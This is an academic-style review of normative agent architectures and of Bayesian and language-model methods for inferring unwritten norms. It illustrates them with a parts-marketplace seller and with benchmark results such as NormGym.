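AgentSpeak(L) is a programming language in which an agent has a library of plans, each with a triggering event, conditions for use and a list of steps. In Normative AgentSpeak(L), an agent edits this library when it accepts a new norm. It adds a plan to carry out an obligation and suppresses any plans that contain a prohibited action. The changes follow the norm's activation and expiry conditions. N-Jason extends this approach by scheduling the agent's intentions according to deadline and priority, which would help a seller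 with several shipments due.

These methods can block more than the norm forbids. In Normative AgentSpeak(L), a norm can cover either one very specific use of a plan or every use of it. A seller's plan for posting an offer marked "new" is legitimate for some pumps but not others, so suppressing the whole plan would stop the seller from truthfully advertising new pumps. In *Nu-BDI*, Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues object that such architectures restrict autonomy more than the norms require.

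A strict filter also prevents violations that nearly everyone would accept. If the only way to get people out of a flooding building is through an off-limits area, the filter leaves the agent with no plan. Filtering is safe only if the agent always has at least one legal action, as Moses and Tennenholtz required of their rules.

In return, others can rely on a seller with a working filter to be honest even when nobody is watching, which matters on a platform where most violations are hidden inside crates. But the filter can apply the norm only as the seller's program represents it. If the program treats "as new" as a truthful description of a refurbished pump, the filter will allow that description every time.

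Yan and colleagues also list NBDI among the filters, saying that its agents select only desires that comply with the norms they have adopted. The original description in *NBDI*, by Neto, da Silva and de Lucena, is more permissive. The agent first scores how fulfilling each active norm would affect its desires, including any reward, and how violating it would affect them, including any punishment. It then sorts the norms into those it intends to fulfil and those it intends to violate. The norms it intends to fulfil raise the priority of the desires and plans they require and lower the priority of those they forbid. The agent could still choose a forbidden plan if that plan's priority started far enough above the others.

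### Ranking plans by their violations

Meneguzzi and colleagues' own architecture, ν-BDI (the Greek letter stands for "norm" and sounds like "new"), keeps every plan available and gives each one a score:

$$utility = base + f \cdot w_f - v \cdot w_v$$

The base is the value of the plan's goals to the agent, $f$ is the number of norms the plan fulfils, $v$ is the number it violates, and $w_f$ and $w_v$ are their respective weights. The agent carries out the plan with the highest score.

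To count a plan's violations, the agent simulates it step by step, updating its beliefs and norms as it goes, because early steps can activate norms that later steps break. Meneguzzi and colleagues illustrate this with a flood, in which an agent has to isolate area 1, evacuate its people to another area, and bring in emergency services from a third. Isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, which activates a prohibition on evacuating anyone to area 2. Another norm requires the emergency services to come from areas 2 to 4. The agent has six ways to carry out the plan, and each norm adds one point if followed and subtracts one if broken. Evacuating to area 3 and bringing services from area 4 scores 2. Evacuating to area 2 and bringing services from area 5 breaks both norms and scores −2. The other four options each break one norm and score 0.

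Suppose an honest offer is worth 3 to the seller and fulfils one norm, while a false offer is worth 7 and violates one. If both weights are 1, the honest offer scores 4 and the false one 6, so the seller lies. If both weights are 3, the scores are 6 and 4, so the seller tells the truth. A designer can also turn the ranking back into a filter by setting the base and $w_f$ to zero and rejecting any plan with a negative score.

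The agent's decision therefore depends mostly on the weights, and the formula gives no way to set them. In this simple version they are also the same for every norm, so a late invoice counts as much as a false description. The simulation assumes that actions always succeed, so the agent cannot foresee a violation that happens because a carrier loses the pump.

### Choosing to violate

López y López and colleagues credit several researchers with recognising that compliance should be an agent's own decision, including Castelfranchi, Dignum and colleagues in *Deliberative Normative Agents* (1999). In Castelfranchi and colleagues' architecture, as Neto and colleagues summarise it, agents adopt norms, which then influence the desires and plans they select. Because norms only influence these choices, an agent can know a norm, accept that it applies, and still break it on purpose when something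 else outweighs it.

In López y López and colleagues' 2004 model, adopting a norm is a separate step from obeying it. An agent adopts a new norm if the norm is addressed to it, a recognised authority issued it, and the agent has a reason to remain in the society. If a buyer sent a message that all sellers must ship free of charge, a seller would not adopt this as a norm, because the buyer is not a recognised authority.

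The agent then decides whether to comply by weighing the goals that compliance would hinder, the goals that the reward would help, and the goals that the punishment would hinder, according to how important each goal is to it. If it complies, it takes on the norm's goals, gives up those that conflict with them, and stops working on anything that the reward will provide anyway. If it refuses, it gives up the goals that the punishment will put out of reach. For example, a seller that decides to post a false description and accept a week's suspension should drop its plan to launch a new pump during that week.

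This model assumes that every violation is punished. On the parts platform, violations often go unpunished, so a seller using this model would comply more often than its interests required.

### The compliance calculation

Let $G$ be the gain from a violation, $p$ the probability that somebody detects it, and $S$ the loss that the sanction then causes. An agent that cares only about its expected payoff complies when

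$$G < pS$$

The seller gains 4 by misdescribing a pump. If the fine is 10, the seller should comply when the chance of detection is above 0.4. If only one buyer in four would notice, the expected fine is 2.5, so the seller does better to cheat. At that rate of detection, the fine would have to exceed 16 to deter it.

The threshold falls if a seller that gets caught must also refund the extra 4. The seller then keeps its gain only when nobody notices, so it complies when $(1-p)G < pS$. With a fine of 10, a detection probability of about 0.29 is enough. Mistaken fines raise the threshold. If honest sellers are fined with probability $q$, honesty reduces the expected fine by only $(p-q)S$. With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.2$, that reduction is 3, which is less than the gain of 4, so the seller cheats even though others catch half of all violations.

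All of this treats each sale separately, whereas a seller that loses its account also loses its later sales. A Markov decision process can take these into account. It is a model of choice over time that gives, for each state $s$ and action $a$, an immediate payoff $R(s,a)$ and the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of each possible next state $s'$. The value of being in a state is what the agent can get by choosing the best action there and continuing to choose well:

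$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \delta \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \right]$$

According to Yan and colleagues, Fagundes and colleagues extended this framework to self-interested agents that reason about norms. In these models, enforcement depends on imperfect observation, and an agent is penalised if its violation is detected. The agent compares the expected utility of complying with that of violating.

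Suppose an honest seller earns 3 in each period and $\delta = 0.9$. Its place on the platform is worth $3/(1-0.9) = 30$, of which 27 comes from later periods. If the sanction is permanent exclusion from the next period on, the seller complies when $4 < 27p$, so the probability of detection must be above about 0.15. Exclusion therefore deters cheating even if only one buyer in four notices it, whereas a fine of 10 did not at that detection rate.

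The calculation is easy, but some of its inputs are hard to estimate. The seller knows what it gains from a false description, but it has to estimate how often buyers notice and what they will do about it. With a fine of 10, a newcomer that puts the chance of detection at 0.2 when it is really 0.6 will expect to gain 2 from each lie but will lose 2 on average. Deciding this way also makes the seller less dependable to others, because it may be honest at a detection probability of 0.41 and dishonest at 0.39, and buyers cannot see its estimate. Adding more factors doesn't necessarily help. The MaNEA architecture also puts numbers on the uncertainty of beliefs and on each norm's importance and relevance, but Meneguzzi and colleagues note that designers would struggle to set these numbers and that their combined effect may be unpredictable.

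López y López and colleagues object instead that rules based on gains and losses or on the chance of getting caught are too specific to capture the different ways in which autonomous agents treat norms. López y López's earlier thesis, *Social Power and Norms* (2003), sets out strategies such as social, fearful, greedy, rebellious and opportunistic, along with others based on imitation and reciprocation. A defender of the calculation could always add a wish to return favours to the payoff, but someone would then have to decide how much profit a favour is worth.

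### When two norms conflict

Sometimes an agent will violate a norm whatever it does. This happens to the seller that also trades on a platform that bans mentioning previous owners if its software posts one description to both platforms, because disclosing a refurbishment breaks one norm and hiding it breaks the other. A strict filter would reject the description either way. The seller could decline to list the pump, but an agent that has to act, such as the one managing the flood, may not have that option.

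BOID can resolve a conflict between obligations with its priority numbers, which rank individual obligations as well as whole components. But ranking two obligations can leave out duties that arise only after the choice. Broersen and colleagues take an example from Frank Dignum and others in which Al owes one task to Bob and an incompatible one to Chris, and must tell Bob if Bob's task will not be done. Bob's task is trivial, but failing to tell Bob would badly damage Al's reputation. The duty to tell Bob arises only once Al decides against Bob's task, so comparing only the two tasks leaves it out. The fuller version of BOID therefore works out the complete consequences of each option before choosing.

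Neto and colleagues compare the options numerically. In their example, a rescue team has an obligation to evacuate stranded aid workers and, because the weather is bad, a prohibition on evacuating them. Fulfilling the obligation scores 3, because the team wants to evacuate the workers and would receive two rewards, and violating it scores −1. Fulfilling the prohibition scores −1, and violating it scores −2 because it brings two punishments. Evacuating therefore totals $3 - 2 = 1$, and staying put totals $-1 - 1 = -2$, so the team evacuates and accepts the punishments. Under the paper's own rules, a punishment that obliges the team to hand back equipment would count as 0 and not −1, but the team would still evacuate.

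ν-BDI can detect a direct clash between an obligation and a prohibition, but Meneguzzi and colleagues leave the method of resolving it open. They also leave for later work the harder cases in which fulfilling one norm leads indirectly to violating another.

If the conflict comes from belonging to two societies, the agent can leave one of them. In López y López and colleagues' model, the comparison that leads an agent to join a society can also keep it there. The agent may also stay because it has not yet done something it decided to do, or because another member could harm it if it left. A seller that has taken payment for ten pumps and means to keep its commitments would therefore ship the pumps before closing its account.

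### Norm-unaware, norm-aware and value-aware agents

An agent could also try to get one of the conflicting norms changed. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* uses the term "value-aware" for agents that can take part in changing norms, a third level beyond norm-unaware and norm-aware agents.

A norm-unaware agent can still behave well. If a seller's program copies each pump's condition from an accurate warehouse database, its descriptions will be true even though the program doesn't represent the norm. But the designer has to rewrite the program if the platform redefines "new". The architectures described above are norm-aware. Most start from norms that somebody has already written down, although one, EMIL-A, can also recognise norms for itself.

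A value-aware agent does everything a norm-aware one does, and also reasons about which values a norm supports. A seller might argue that "new" should include unopened returns, because this would reduce waste without misleading anyone about quality. The easiest way for an agent to seek a change is to tell whoever maintains the rules what it would like to do without being sanctioned. Proposing the wording of a new norm is harder. The other agents may then vote on the proposal, so they need to predict its effects, and a selfish agent will support it only if it expects to benefit. Yan and colleagues' design allows for a component that revises norms, but their case study leaves it out.

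Revising norms while a system runs also creates work for agents that had no part in the decision. A plan that complied with every norm when an agent adopted it may violate one halfway through. If the platform let sellers list unopened returns as new and then reversed its decision, a seller with forty such offers posted would have to find and correct them before buyers held it to the new definition.

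## Inferring the norms in force from what others do

A seller can correct its listings after a norm changes only if it finds out about the change, and often nobody tells it. In *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues explain that a newcomer may not receive a list of norms, because members may never have written them down, may lack a shared vocabulary for them, or may mislead the newcomer on purpose. The newcomer then has to infer the norms from what members do, which researchers call norm identification or norm recognition.

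An agent's conduct is ambiguous evidence of the norms in force. If every seller on the parts platform ships its pumps upright, a norm may require this, pumps may leak when they lie on their side, or the sellers may all have copied the same packing instructions. A newcomer that ships a pump on its side will break a norm in the first case, ruin a pump in the second and harm nobody in the third. Members also break norms, so a single pump shipped on its side does not show that the group allows it.

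Sanctions remove some of this ambiguity. In *NormGym* (2026), a simulated world for testing newcomers, compliant behaviour narrows down the possible norms, while sanctions show directly which acts the community rejects. Some early algorithms relied on sanctions alone. *Internal agent architecture for norm identification*, by Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, describes an agent that works out the norm for using a park without being told, and related work by the same group looks for the situations in which sanctions occur. An observer can recognise a sanction without knowing the norm, just as a passer-by can tell that someone is angry without hearing the words. But in a group that mostly complies, there are few sanctions to learn from.

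### Comparing what agents did with what they could have done

In *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, Oren and Meneguzzi (2020) infer norms from compliance instead. Their method needs a record of what agents did while pursuing their goals and a plan library that lists the ways to carry out each task. It produces possible obligations and prohibitions, each tied to a task.

Suppose a newcomer watches people travel from Aberdeen to Paris, and the plan library contains one route through London and another through Amsterdam. The algorithm works out which plan a traveller is following, much as a parser works out the grammar of a sentence. It marks everything in that plan as possibly obligatory and certainly not prohibited. Then it generates the other plans with the same start and goal, and marks whatever the traveller avoided as possibly prohibited. If everyone goes through Amsterdam,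 the newcomer will suspect that passing through Amsterdam is obligatory and that passing through London is prohibited.

The basic version assumes that nobody violates a norm, so one traveller who changes planes in London permanently removes both suspicions. An extended version counts the evidence for and against each possible norm, and accepts the norm if the ratio of supporting to opposing evidence exceeds a threshold. If forty travellers avoid London and two do not, the ratio is 20, so a threshold of 10 would preserve the prohibition.

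The extension handles obligations less well. Its pseudocode counts evidence for an obligation whenever an agent performs the act, but never counts evidence against it. The list of suspected obligations therefore grows with the number of observations, as Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge. They suggest that some of these may be informal conventions that agents follow because they have no alternative or because the alternatives are worse. Travellers may avoid London only because the flights cost more, and the algorithm cannot yet distinguish such a preference from a norm.

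Oren and Meneguzzi report one unpublished trial of a simpler version of the method on a simulated road network. This version identified the norms when every driver complied, but produced many false obligations when given few journeys.

### From prescriptions to normative beliefs

An agent can separate habits from norms more directly by listening for statements that an act is required or wrong. *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better* (Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte, 2013) describes an architecture that does this, called EMIL-A. Each input to its norm recognition module records the agent that acted or spoke, the action concerned, the type of input, and the agent that observed it. The type can be a behaviour, a plain assertion, a request, a statement of what one must or may do, or a judgement of what is right or wrong.

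In EMIL-A, only a statement of duty or a judgement of right and wrong can start the process of recognising a norm. If a buyer writes "sellers must answer questions within a day", a newcomer built on EMIL-A stores this as a candidate normative belief and starts watching for related inputs, such as how many sellers answer within a day. If the share of sellers who do so passes a threshold, the candidate becomes a normative belief and is stored long-term in the normative board, which ranks norms by how active they seem to be in the group. If no further instances appear within a fixed time, the agent discards the candidate. Separate modules decide whether to adopt the norm as a goal and whether to act on it.

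EMIL-A therefore ignores habits that nobody prescribes, such as photographing pumps against a white background, and rules that members preach but do not follow. The norms it finds need not match the most common behaviour. In the simulations in *Normal = Normative?* (Andrighetto, Campennì and colleagues, 2009), when a barrier stopped agents from moving between social settings, those with a norm recognition module formed new norms regardless of which actions were most frequent.

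EMIL-A cannot learn a norm that everybody follows but nobody mentions. Cranefield and colleagues also object that such an agent must already know how to interpret normative statements, which a newcomer to a society may not.

### Weighing compliance and sanctions together

Cranefield and colleagues combine evidence from conduct with evidence from sanctions. Their newcomer starts with a list of candidate norms, the plans open to the other agents, and estimates of how often agents comply and how often they punish. It ends with the odds that each candidate is in force, compared with there being no norm. The same rule can compare two candidate norms. If $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the candidates and $D$ is a new observation, then

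$$O(H_1 : H_2 \mid D) = O(H_1 : H_2) \cdot \frac{p(D \mid H_1)}{p(D \mid H_2)}$$

The newcomer multiplies its current odds by how many times more probable the observation is under one candidate than under the other. For sanctions, let $u$ be the chance that an agent is punished for no normative reason, $n$ the chance that somebody notices a violation, and $k$ the chance that a noticed violation draws a sanction. The probability of seeing a sanction after an act is $u + (1-u)nk$ if the act violates the candidate norm and $u$ if it does not.

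Suppose a newcomer to the parts platform wants to know whether it may describe unopened returns as "new". A strict norm would forbid this and a lenient norm would allow it. The newcomer watches ten sellers list pumps that it can identify by serial number as unopened returns. Nine mention the return, and one writes "new". A buyer then publicly refuses to deal with the seller that wrote "new".

The newcomer assumes that 10 per cent of sellers would violate a strict norm. It also assumes that under a lenient norm 80 per cent would mention the return anyway, because it explains a low price. With $u = 0.01$, $n = 0.5$ and $k = 0.6$, the observations have these probabilities:

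| Observation | Under the strict norm | Under the lenient norm | Effect on the odds of the strict norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listing mentions the return | 0.9 | 0.8 | × 1.125 |
| A listing says "new" | 0.1 | 0.2 | × 0.5 |
| A sanction follows the listing that says "new" | 0.307 | 0.01 | × 30.7 |

The nine listings that mention the return multiply the odds by $1.125^9$, or about 2.9, and the one containing the word "new" halves them. If the newcomer began with even odds, the odds after ten listings are 1.44 to 1 in favour of the strict norm, a probability of 59 per cent. The sanction raises the odds to about 44 to 1, or 98 per cent. The lack of sanctions after the other nine listings does not change the odds, because it is equally probable under both norms.

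The sanction has much more effect because sellers often mention returns whichever norm is in force, but buyers rarely punish a seller that has done nothing wrong. It would take about 29 more listings that mention the return to move the odds as far as the one sanction did. If the listing that said "new" had gone unpunished, the odds would have fallen back to almost exactly even.

The result depends on these assumptions. If one act in ten drew punishment for no normative reason, the sanction would multiply the odds by only 3.7, about as much as 11 compliant listings would. Newcomers therefore learn less from punishment when it is erratic. Compliance is strong evidence when agents would otherwise have little reason to behave that way. If only 20 per cent of sellers would mention a return under the lenient norm, each listing that did so would multiply the odds by 4.5, and three of them would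 outweigh the sanction.

Cranefield and colleagues tested their method on simulated agents that moved around a network of 35 points under seven norms. The learner adopted the candidate norms with the highest odds, which did not have to match the seven exactly. The test measured what share of the routes it then chose were compliant (precision) and what share of the compliant routes it allowed itself (recall). When agents disregarded the norms 1 per cent of the time, precision was about 65 per cent and recall about 96 per cent after 20 observations. When agents always disregarded the norms, so that the learner could infer them only from sanctions, precision was still 57 per cent and recall 74 per cent.

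The older methods based on sanctions alone or on plan recognition had recall of about 5 per cent or less after 20 observations, because they inferred norms that ruled out nearly every acceptable route. The comparison favours the Bayesian method somewhat, since the norms came from its own formal language. The setting also made learning easier, because agents noticed 99 per cent of violations and punished 99 per cent of those. Even so, about a third of the routes the learner chose broke a norm.

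### Learning several norms at once

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, use no sanctions. Their learner assumes that the other agents all know the same norms and mostly comply with them while pursuing their own interests. When an agent passes up something it would want, a norm may explain why. The learner takes a list of candidate rules and a record of everyone's actions, and assigns a probability to each rule.

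The learner updates each rule $\nu$ separately. After seeing an agent take action $a$ in state $s$, it computes

$$P_{new}(\nu) \propto \pi(a \mid s, \nu)\, P_{old}(\nu), \qquad \pi(a \mid s, \nu) \propto \exp\big(Q^{\nu}(s,a)\big)$$

Here $Q^{\nu}(s,a)$ is the long-term value of the action to an agent that follows the rule. Suppose that, without any rule, taking an apple from a neighbour's land is worth 0.9 to an agent and walking past it is worth 0.2. The agent then walks past with probability 0.33. If a rule against taking the apple lowers the value of taking it by 1, that probability rises to 0.57. Each time an agent walks past, the odds that the rule is in force therefore grow by a factor of about 1.7. In the experiments, each rule began at a probability of 0.05 and counted as learned at 0.95. With these illustrative values, learning the rule would take eleven such observations.

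The experiments took place in a simulated orchard beside a river that gradually became polluted, which slowed the apples' growth. Three experienced agents followed five norms. One forbade taking apples from another agent's territory, and another required the agent acting as cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps once more than 30 per cent of it was dirty. A fourth agent had 300 steps to identify the norms from 68 candidates. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran each condition 13 times.

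By the end of the run, the learner had acquired 83 per cent of the real norms on average, whereas learners that adjust their behaviour by trial and error can need millions of steps. But only 32 per cent of the rules this learner had acquired were real, or roughly four real norms and nine false ones. More observation did not solve the problem, as that share had fallen from 47 per cent a quarter of the way through the run.

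Some of the false norms came from physical regularities. The learner inferred that agents must not move when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty, because regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty. Others came from overlap between candidate rules. A rule that applies above 30 per cent dirt also covers every case above 40 per cent, and because the learner updated each rule separately, the same conduct counted in favour of both. The learner also missed a real norm that required the farmer to pay the cleaner. The farmer had to chase the cleaner around the orchard to pay and often failed, and the learner counted these failures as evidence against the norm.

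A newcomer that believed in nine nonexistent prohibitions on the parts platform might break no real norm but refuse a good deal of legitimate business. How much evidence it should demand before accepting a norm depends on whether lost trade or a sanction would harm it more.

These learners were also designed with a motivation to comply. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that sanctions would matter where nobody can control the agents' motivations, as is usual in an open system. Their results therefore show how agents can learn what the norms are, but not whether self-interested agents would keep following them.

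### Norms that are not on the list

A newcomer cannot always list the candidate norms in advance. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) replaces the list with a grammar that can generate infinitely many norms and gives simpler ones a higher initial probability. The learner starts with a random norm, repeatedly changes part of it, and tends to keep a change if the new norm explains the observations better.

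In their test, a robot arm moved coloured blocks between three zones. After putting a red block in zone 1, it had to put the next block in zone 2, except that it could always put square blocks in zone 3. When the robot disregarded the norm in up to about a quarter of its runs, the most probable candidate was the true norm or an equivalent one. At higher rates, "no norm" sometimes scored better. This is partly because the grammar gives "no norm" an initial probability of one half, but it is also a reasonable conclusion, since a rule that agents often ignore can look the same as no rule.

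Language models could supply candidate norms in ordinary words. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest using one to set the initial probabilities of norms. *Reading the Room* (2026) prompts a language-model newcomer to look for counterexamples to its current hypothesis, work out what was wrong and revise it.

### How hard recognition is in theory

More observation or computing power will not always help an agent identify the norms in force. In *Normative Multiagent Systems*, Huang, Ruan and colleagues consider a newcomer that knows a finite set of possible normative systems, one of which is in force, and sees only part of what happens. They ask whether the newcomer is certain to identify the right system eventually, however it behaves, and if not, whether it could do so by choosing its actions cleverly.

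In one example, a producer serves its customers either in a fixed rotation or in the order in which they asked. If all the customers keep asking for the same goods, a newcomer may see the same sequence under both systems and never be able to tell them apart. If it can cancel its request and ask again, it may learn from the order of service which system is in force, but a newcomer that never tries this may not find out.

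A polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, can decide whether identification is certain. Deciding whether clever behaviour could succeed is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem.

This result concerns the worst case for a designer who has a complete model of the system and wants to know in advance whether the norms can be identified. A newcomer that updates its odds has a much easier task, which need not take enormous computing power. It needs only a likelihood for each candidate at each observation, and it can act on a probability of 95 per cent without waiting for certainty.

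The designer's check can still take a lot of computation despite the polynomial-time result, because Huang and colleagues measure the size of a system by its number of states, which grows very quickly with the number of agents. Twenty sellers that can each be in ten conditions give $10^{20}$ states. Their model also treats norms as constraints that nobody can break, so a single act that a candidate norm forbids would rule that norm out for good, whereas on the parts platform the act might only be a violation. Visible sanctions, however, could help a newcomer distinguish norms that produce the same conduct.

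### Where inference fails

Norms for rare situations leave little evidence. In the robot test, a ban on putting green squares in zone 1 has the same effect as a ban on putting any green block there if the only green block is square. A newcomer that learns the wrong ban will behave correctly until a green triangle arrives. Similarly, a newcomer that sees sellers describe pumps every day may never see one compensate a buyer for a misdescribed pump, because that duty arises only after a violation. Oren and Meneguzzi's notation cannot express such duties.

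A norm that everyone obeys produces no violations and so no justified sanctions. The newcomer sees only compliance, which is weak evidence of a norm if agents might have behaved the same way without it. It may then rely on expectations from elsewhere, as people do. In the experiment in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019), participants were often certain that a norm existed before they had seen anyone act. Such confidence is hard to correct when it is mistaken. If the newcomer on the parts platform had come from a lenient market and started with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the lenient norm, it would still have given that norm a probability of about 69 per cent after the ten listings and the sanction. It could ask another member, or list one cheap part as "new" and see what happens, but the listing risks a sanction.

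Silent sanctions can mislead onlookers. A buyer that quietly stops ordering from a dishonest seller punishes it, but other agents can't see the punishment. An onlooker that expects visible sanctions will take their apparent absence as evidence that the seller did nothing wrong. With the numbers in the worked example, each violation that seems to go unpunished multiplies the odds of the strict norm by 0.7, on top of the halving for the violation itself. If the onlooker knows that only 3 per cent of violations draw a visible sanction, the factor is 0.97, so it avoids the mistake but learns almost nothing from seeing no sanction.

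Norms can also change while a newcomer is learning them, and old evidence then delays the correction. Suppose the newcomer watches a hundred listings under the strict norm, and the platform then switches to the lenient one without announcing it. Leaving sanctions aside, the newcomer would need to see about eighty more listings on average just to return to the odds it started with. Giving less weight to older observations speeds up the correction, but it also makes the newcomer less certain of norms that have not changed.

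Learners' mistakes can change the norms. In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave six agents limited lifespans, and a novice replaced each agent that died. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations disappeared even when they lived for 600. A novice could learn a role's obligations only from the one other agent in that role. Agents also reconsidered which norms to follow every ten steps, so they often abandoned an obligation halfway through, which gave novices less to learn from. When three learners started with no norms, they came to agree on some, but many served no purpose, such as a rule against moving while facing east.

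## How well language-model agents learn unfamiliar norms

An agent built on a large language model can infer a likely norm without a list of candidates or a grammar, because its training text describes many kinds of human conduct. This also makes it hard to test whether the agent can learn an unfamiliar norm. If a language-model seller on the parts platform describes a refurbished pump honestly, it may have inferred the norm from other sellers, or it may be drawing on training text about buyers disliking false descriptions. It could not infer from that text whether this platform lets sellers list unopened returns as new.

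Researchers test models on arbitrary norms, such as a rule that everyone must leave a café by the left-hand door. Because the experimenters pick the rule, a model can't know from its training which one applies. Human groups also enforce many silly rules like this, which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare.

### Fifty hidden norms in a grid world

*NormGym* places a newcomer in a simulated café, drawn as a grid, with five to nine other agents. At each step the newcomer moves one cell or waits. It has to reach two goals in order, such as getting to the counter and then leaving. A hidden norm applies to everyone. Agents can break the norm, but one that does loses 20 points and is marked for one step with a red cross that the others can see. Each goal is worth only 10 points, so a violation never produces a net gain.

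The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. At each step it writes down its best guess at the norm and how confident it is. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so there are always violations to observe. The experimenters then freeze the guess and test the newcomer in six new episodes, three in the café and three in an unfamiliar place such as a bank or a library. In each episode, the shortest route to the goals breaks the norm, so the newcomer cannot comply by accident. An episode counts as a joint success if the newcomer reaches both goals without violating the norm.

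The 50 norms belong to four families. This table gives joint success in the café, in per cent:

| Family | Norms | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Leave only by the left door | 69.4 | 69.4 | 36.1 |
| Procedure | 11 | Never move on three turns in a row | 48.5 | 45.5 | 0.0 |
| Coordination | 16 | Queue in a zigzag | 66.7 | 20.8 | 37.5 |
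| Allocation | 11 | Each colour group has its own door | 30.3 | 48.5 | 15.2 |
| All | 50 | | 55.3 | 44.0 | 24.0 |

In unfamiliar places the overall scores fell only slightly, to 51.3, 40.7 and 16.7 per cent. Four small open-weight models scored 4 per cent or less in both settings.

The errands themselves were easy for the strong models. Claude Opus 5 achieved 95.7 per cent of its goals in the café if violations are ignored. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint score was about 44 per cent, but it rose to 90.7 per cent when the experimenters told the model the norm, so not knowing the norm accounts for about 47 of the 56 points it lost.

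The best human performance was 88.0 per cent, counting only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so each norm had about four attempts. The result shows that people can learn most of these norms from the evidence available, but not how an average person compares with Claude Opus 5.

Reinforcement learners did badly in a different way. *NormGym* trained a separate learner from scratch on each norm for a million steps. Without penalties, one version completed every errand in the café but usually broke the norm. With penalties, its task success fell to 10.7 per cent and its joint success was 8.0 per cent. It spent more than half its steps waiting, which suggests that it had mostly learned to avoid sanctions by doing very little.

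### Own violations teach more than other agents' conduct

The language models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking norms and being sanctioned. Guesses improved most after a model broke a norm itself, less after it saw another agent break one, and hardly at all after it saw an agent comply.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that agents must not move within a distance of 6 of an agent from another colour group. Between steps 40 and 96 it saw other agents make 173 such moves without a sanction, but it gave up the belief only when one of its own moves was sanctioned. In this world every violation gets a red cross, so a single unsanctioned move was enough to refute the belief. The prompt does not include the fact that every violation is sanctioned, but even an observer that expected sanctions for only 3 per cent of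 violations should have cut the odds that the norm existed by a factor of about 190 after 173 unsanctioned moves.

The way the experiment presents the evidence may explain part of this. When the newcomer incurs a sanction, its prompt includes a written notice, and its memory keeps up to five of the older cases. Another agent's sanction appears only as a cross in the current picture. The memory lists where the other agents stood during the last ten steps but not which of them broke the norm, so a model has to write this evidence into its own notes to use it. However, people saw the same crosses, and most reported learning either from watching others or from both kinds of evidence.

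The models' final guesses also contained many rules that did not exist. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43 per cent were spurious, and another 29 per cent just restated the task instructions. When the norm was a queue that bends to the left, the model described the queue correctly, but then added a rule about which way to walk out and listed several areas to avoid. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's Bayesian learner had much the same problem. Claude Opus 5 could still get the highest score because a spurious rule does no harm unless it blocks the way to a goal.

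*NormGym* also reports training a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and testing it on the other 17, which were variants from the same families. Before training, the model had no joint successes. Training it both to choose compliant moves and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm worked best, raising joint success to 13.7 per cent (seven of 51 episodes). Training it only to choose moves achieved 2.0 per cent, and training it only to judge moves produced no joint successes.

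In the training exercises, the model's accuracy at judging other agents' moves rose from 53 to 84 per cent. But it still hardly revised its guesses after watching others, so it had not learned to gather the evidence for itself. A larger model might respond differently to the same training.

### A debate that shuts out newcomers

In *Reading the Room*, a sanction gives an agent much less information about what it did wrong. Three agents discuss expert-level multiple-choice questions, and two of them know a hidden norm about how to write messages. The third, the newcomer, is a small model called Gemma-3 4B, which answers more questions correctly when it can read the others' reasoning. They share that reasoning if its message follows the norm, and otherwise reply only "No response."

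The 48 norms include requirements to put a lightning-bolt emoji in every message, to use the word "true" exactly twice, to start with the invented word "gramblix", and to write "drendal" in place of "and". The newcomer works through 50 questions, mostly watching the other two at first and mostly taking part later.

The simplest version of the newcomer had only a memory of its last ten discussions. It rarely followed the norms and answered fewer than 30 per cent of the questions correctly. Using a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, did not solve the problem. However, nobody had told this newcomer that there was a norm to find. Its prompt encouraged reasoned debate and included an instruction to look for "constructive ways to re-establish dialogue" if the others would not engage. An agent with those instructions could reasonably take "No response." to mean that its argument was weak or that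 the other programs had failed.

The experimenters then added a normative module, a separate component that rewrites the newcomer's draft before the others see it. They tried four designs:

- **Direct Edit** gives a model some transcripts of the other agents' discussions and asks it to make the draft consistent with them.
- **Infer + Edit** first writes a description of the norm and then edits the draft to match it.
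- **Contrastive** compares the other agents' messages with the newcomer's rejected ones.
- **Theory of Mind** estimates what each of the other agents believes the norm to be, and combines these estimates with the newcomer's own guess.

The modules helped a good deal, but unevenly. Direct Edit, the most reliable, followed the norm about 61 per cent of the time. Infer + Edit followed it 63 per cent of the time on Gemma 4 31B, the largest of the three models that powered the modules, but 12 per cent on GPT-5 Nano and 6 per cent on Qwen3 8B. If a module writes a wrong description, every later edit repeats the mistake.

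Performance also depended on the norm. Across the modules, success averaged 61 per cent for inserting a symbol or fixed phrase and 17 per cent for using something an exact number of times. These rates do not separate failing to learn a norm from failing to carry it out, since a model may know that it needs exactly two uses of "true" and still miscount. Other differences are harder to explain this way. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B began its messages with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time when the norm required it, but with "zorbax" less than 2 per cent, although the two norms differ only in the word. The design of the modules may also have lowered some scores. For example, the Contrastive module's editing prompt requires plain text without special characters, which conflicts with every norm that requires an emoji.

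### Copying irrelevant habits

*Reading the Room* next gave the other agents habits that nobody enforces. Suppose the norm requires a smiley face, while one agent also writes in lower case and the other uses exclamation marks. A newcomer that understood the norm would adopt only the smiley face.

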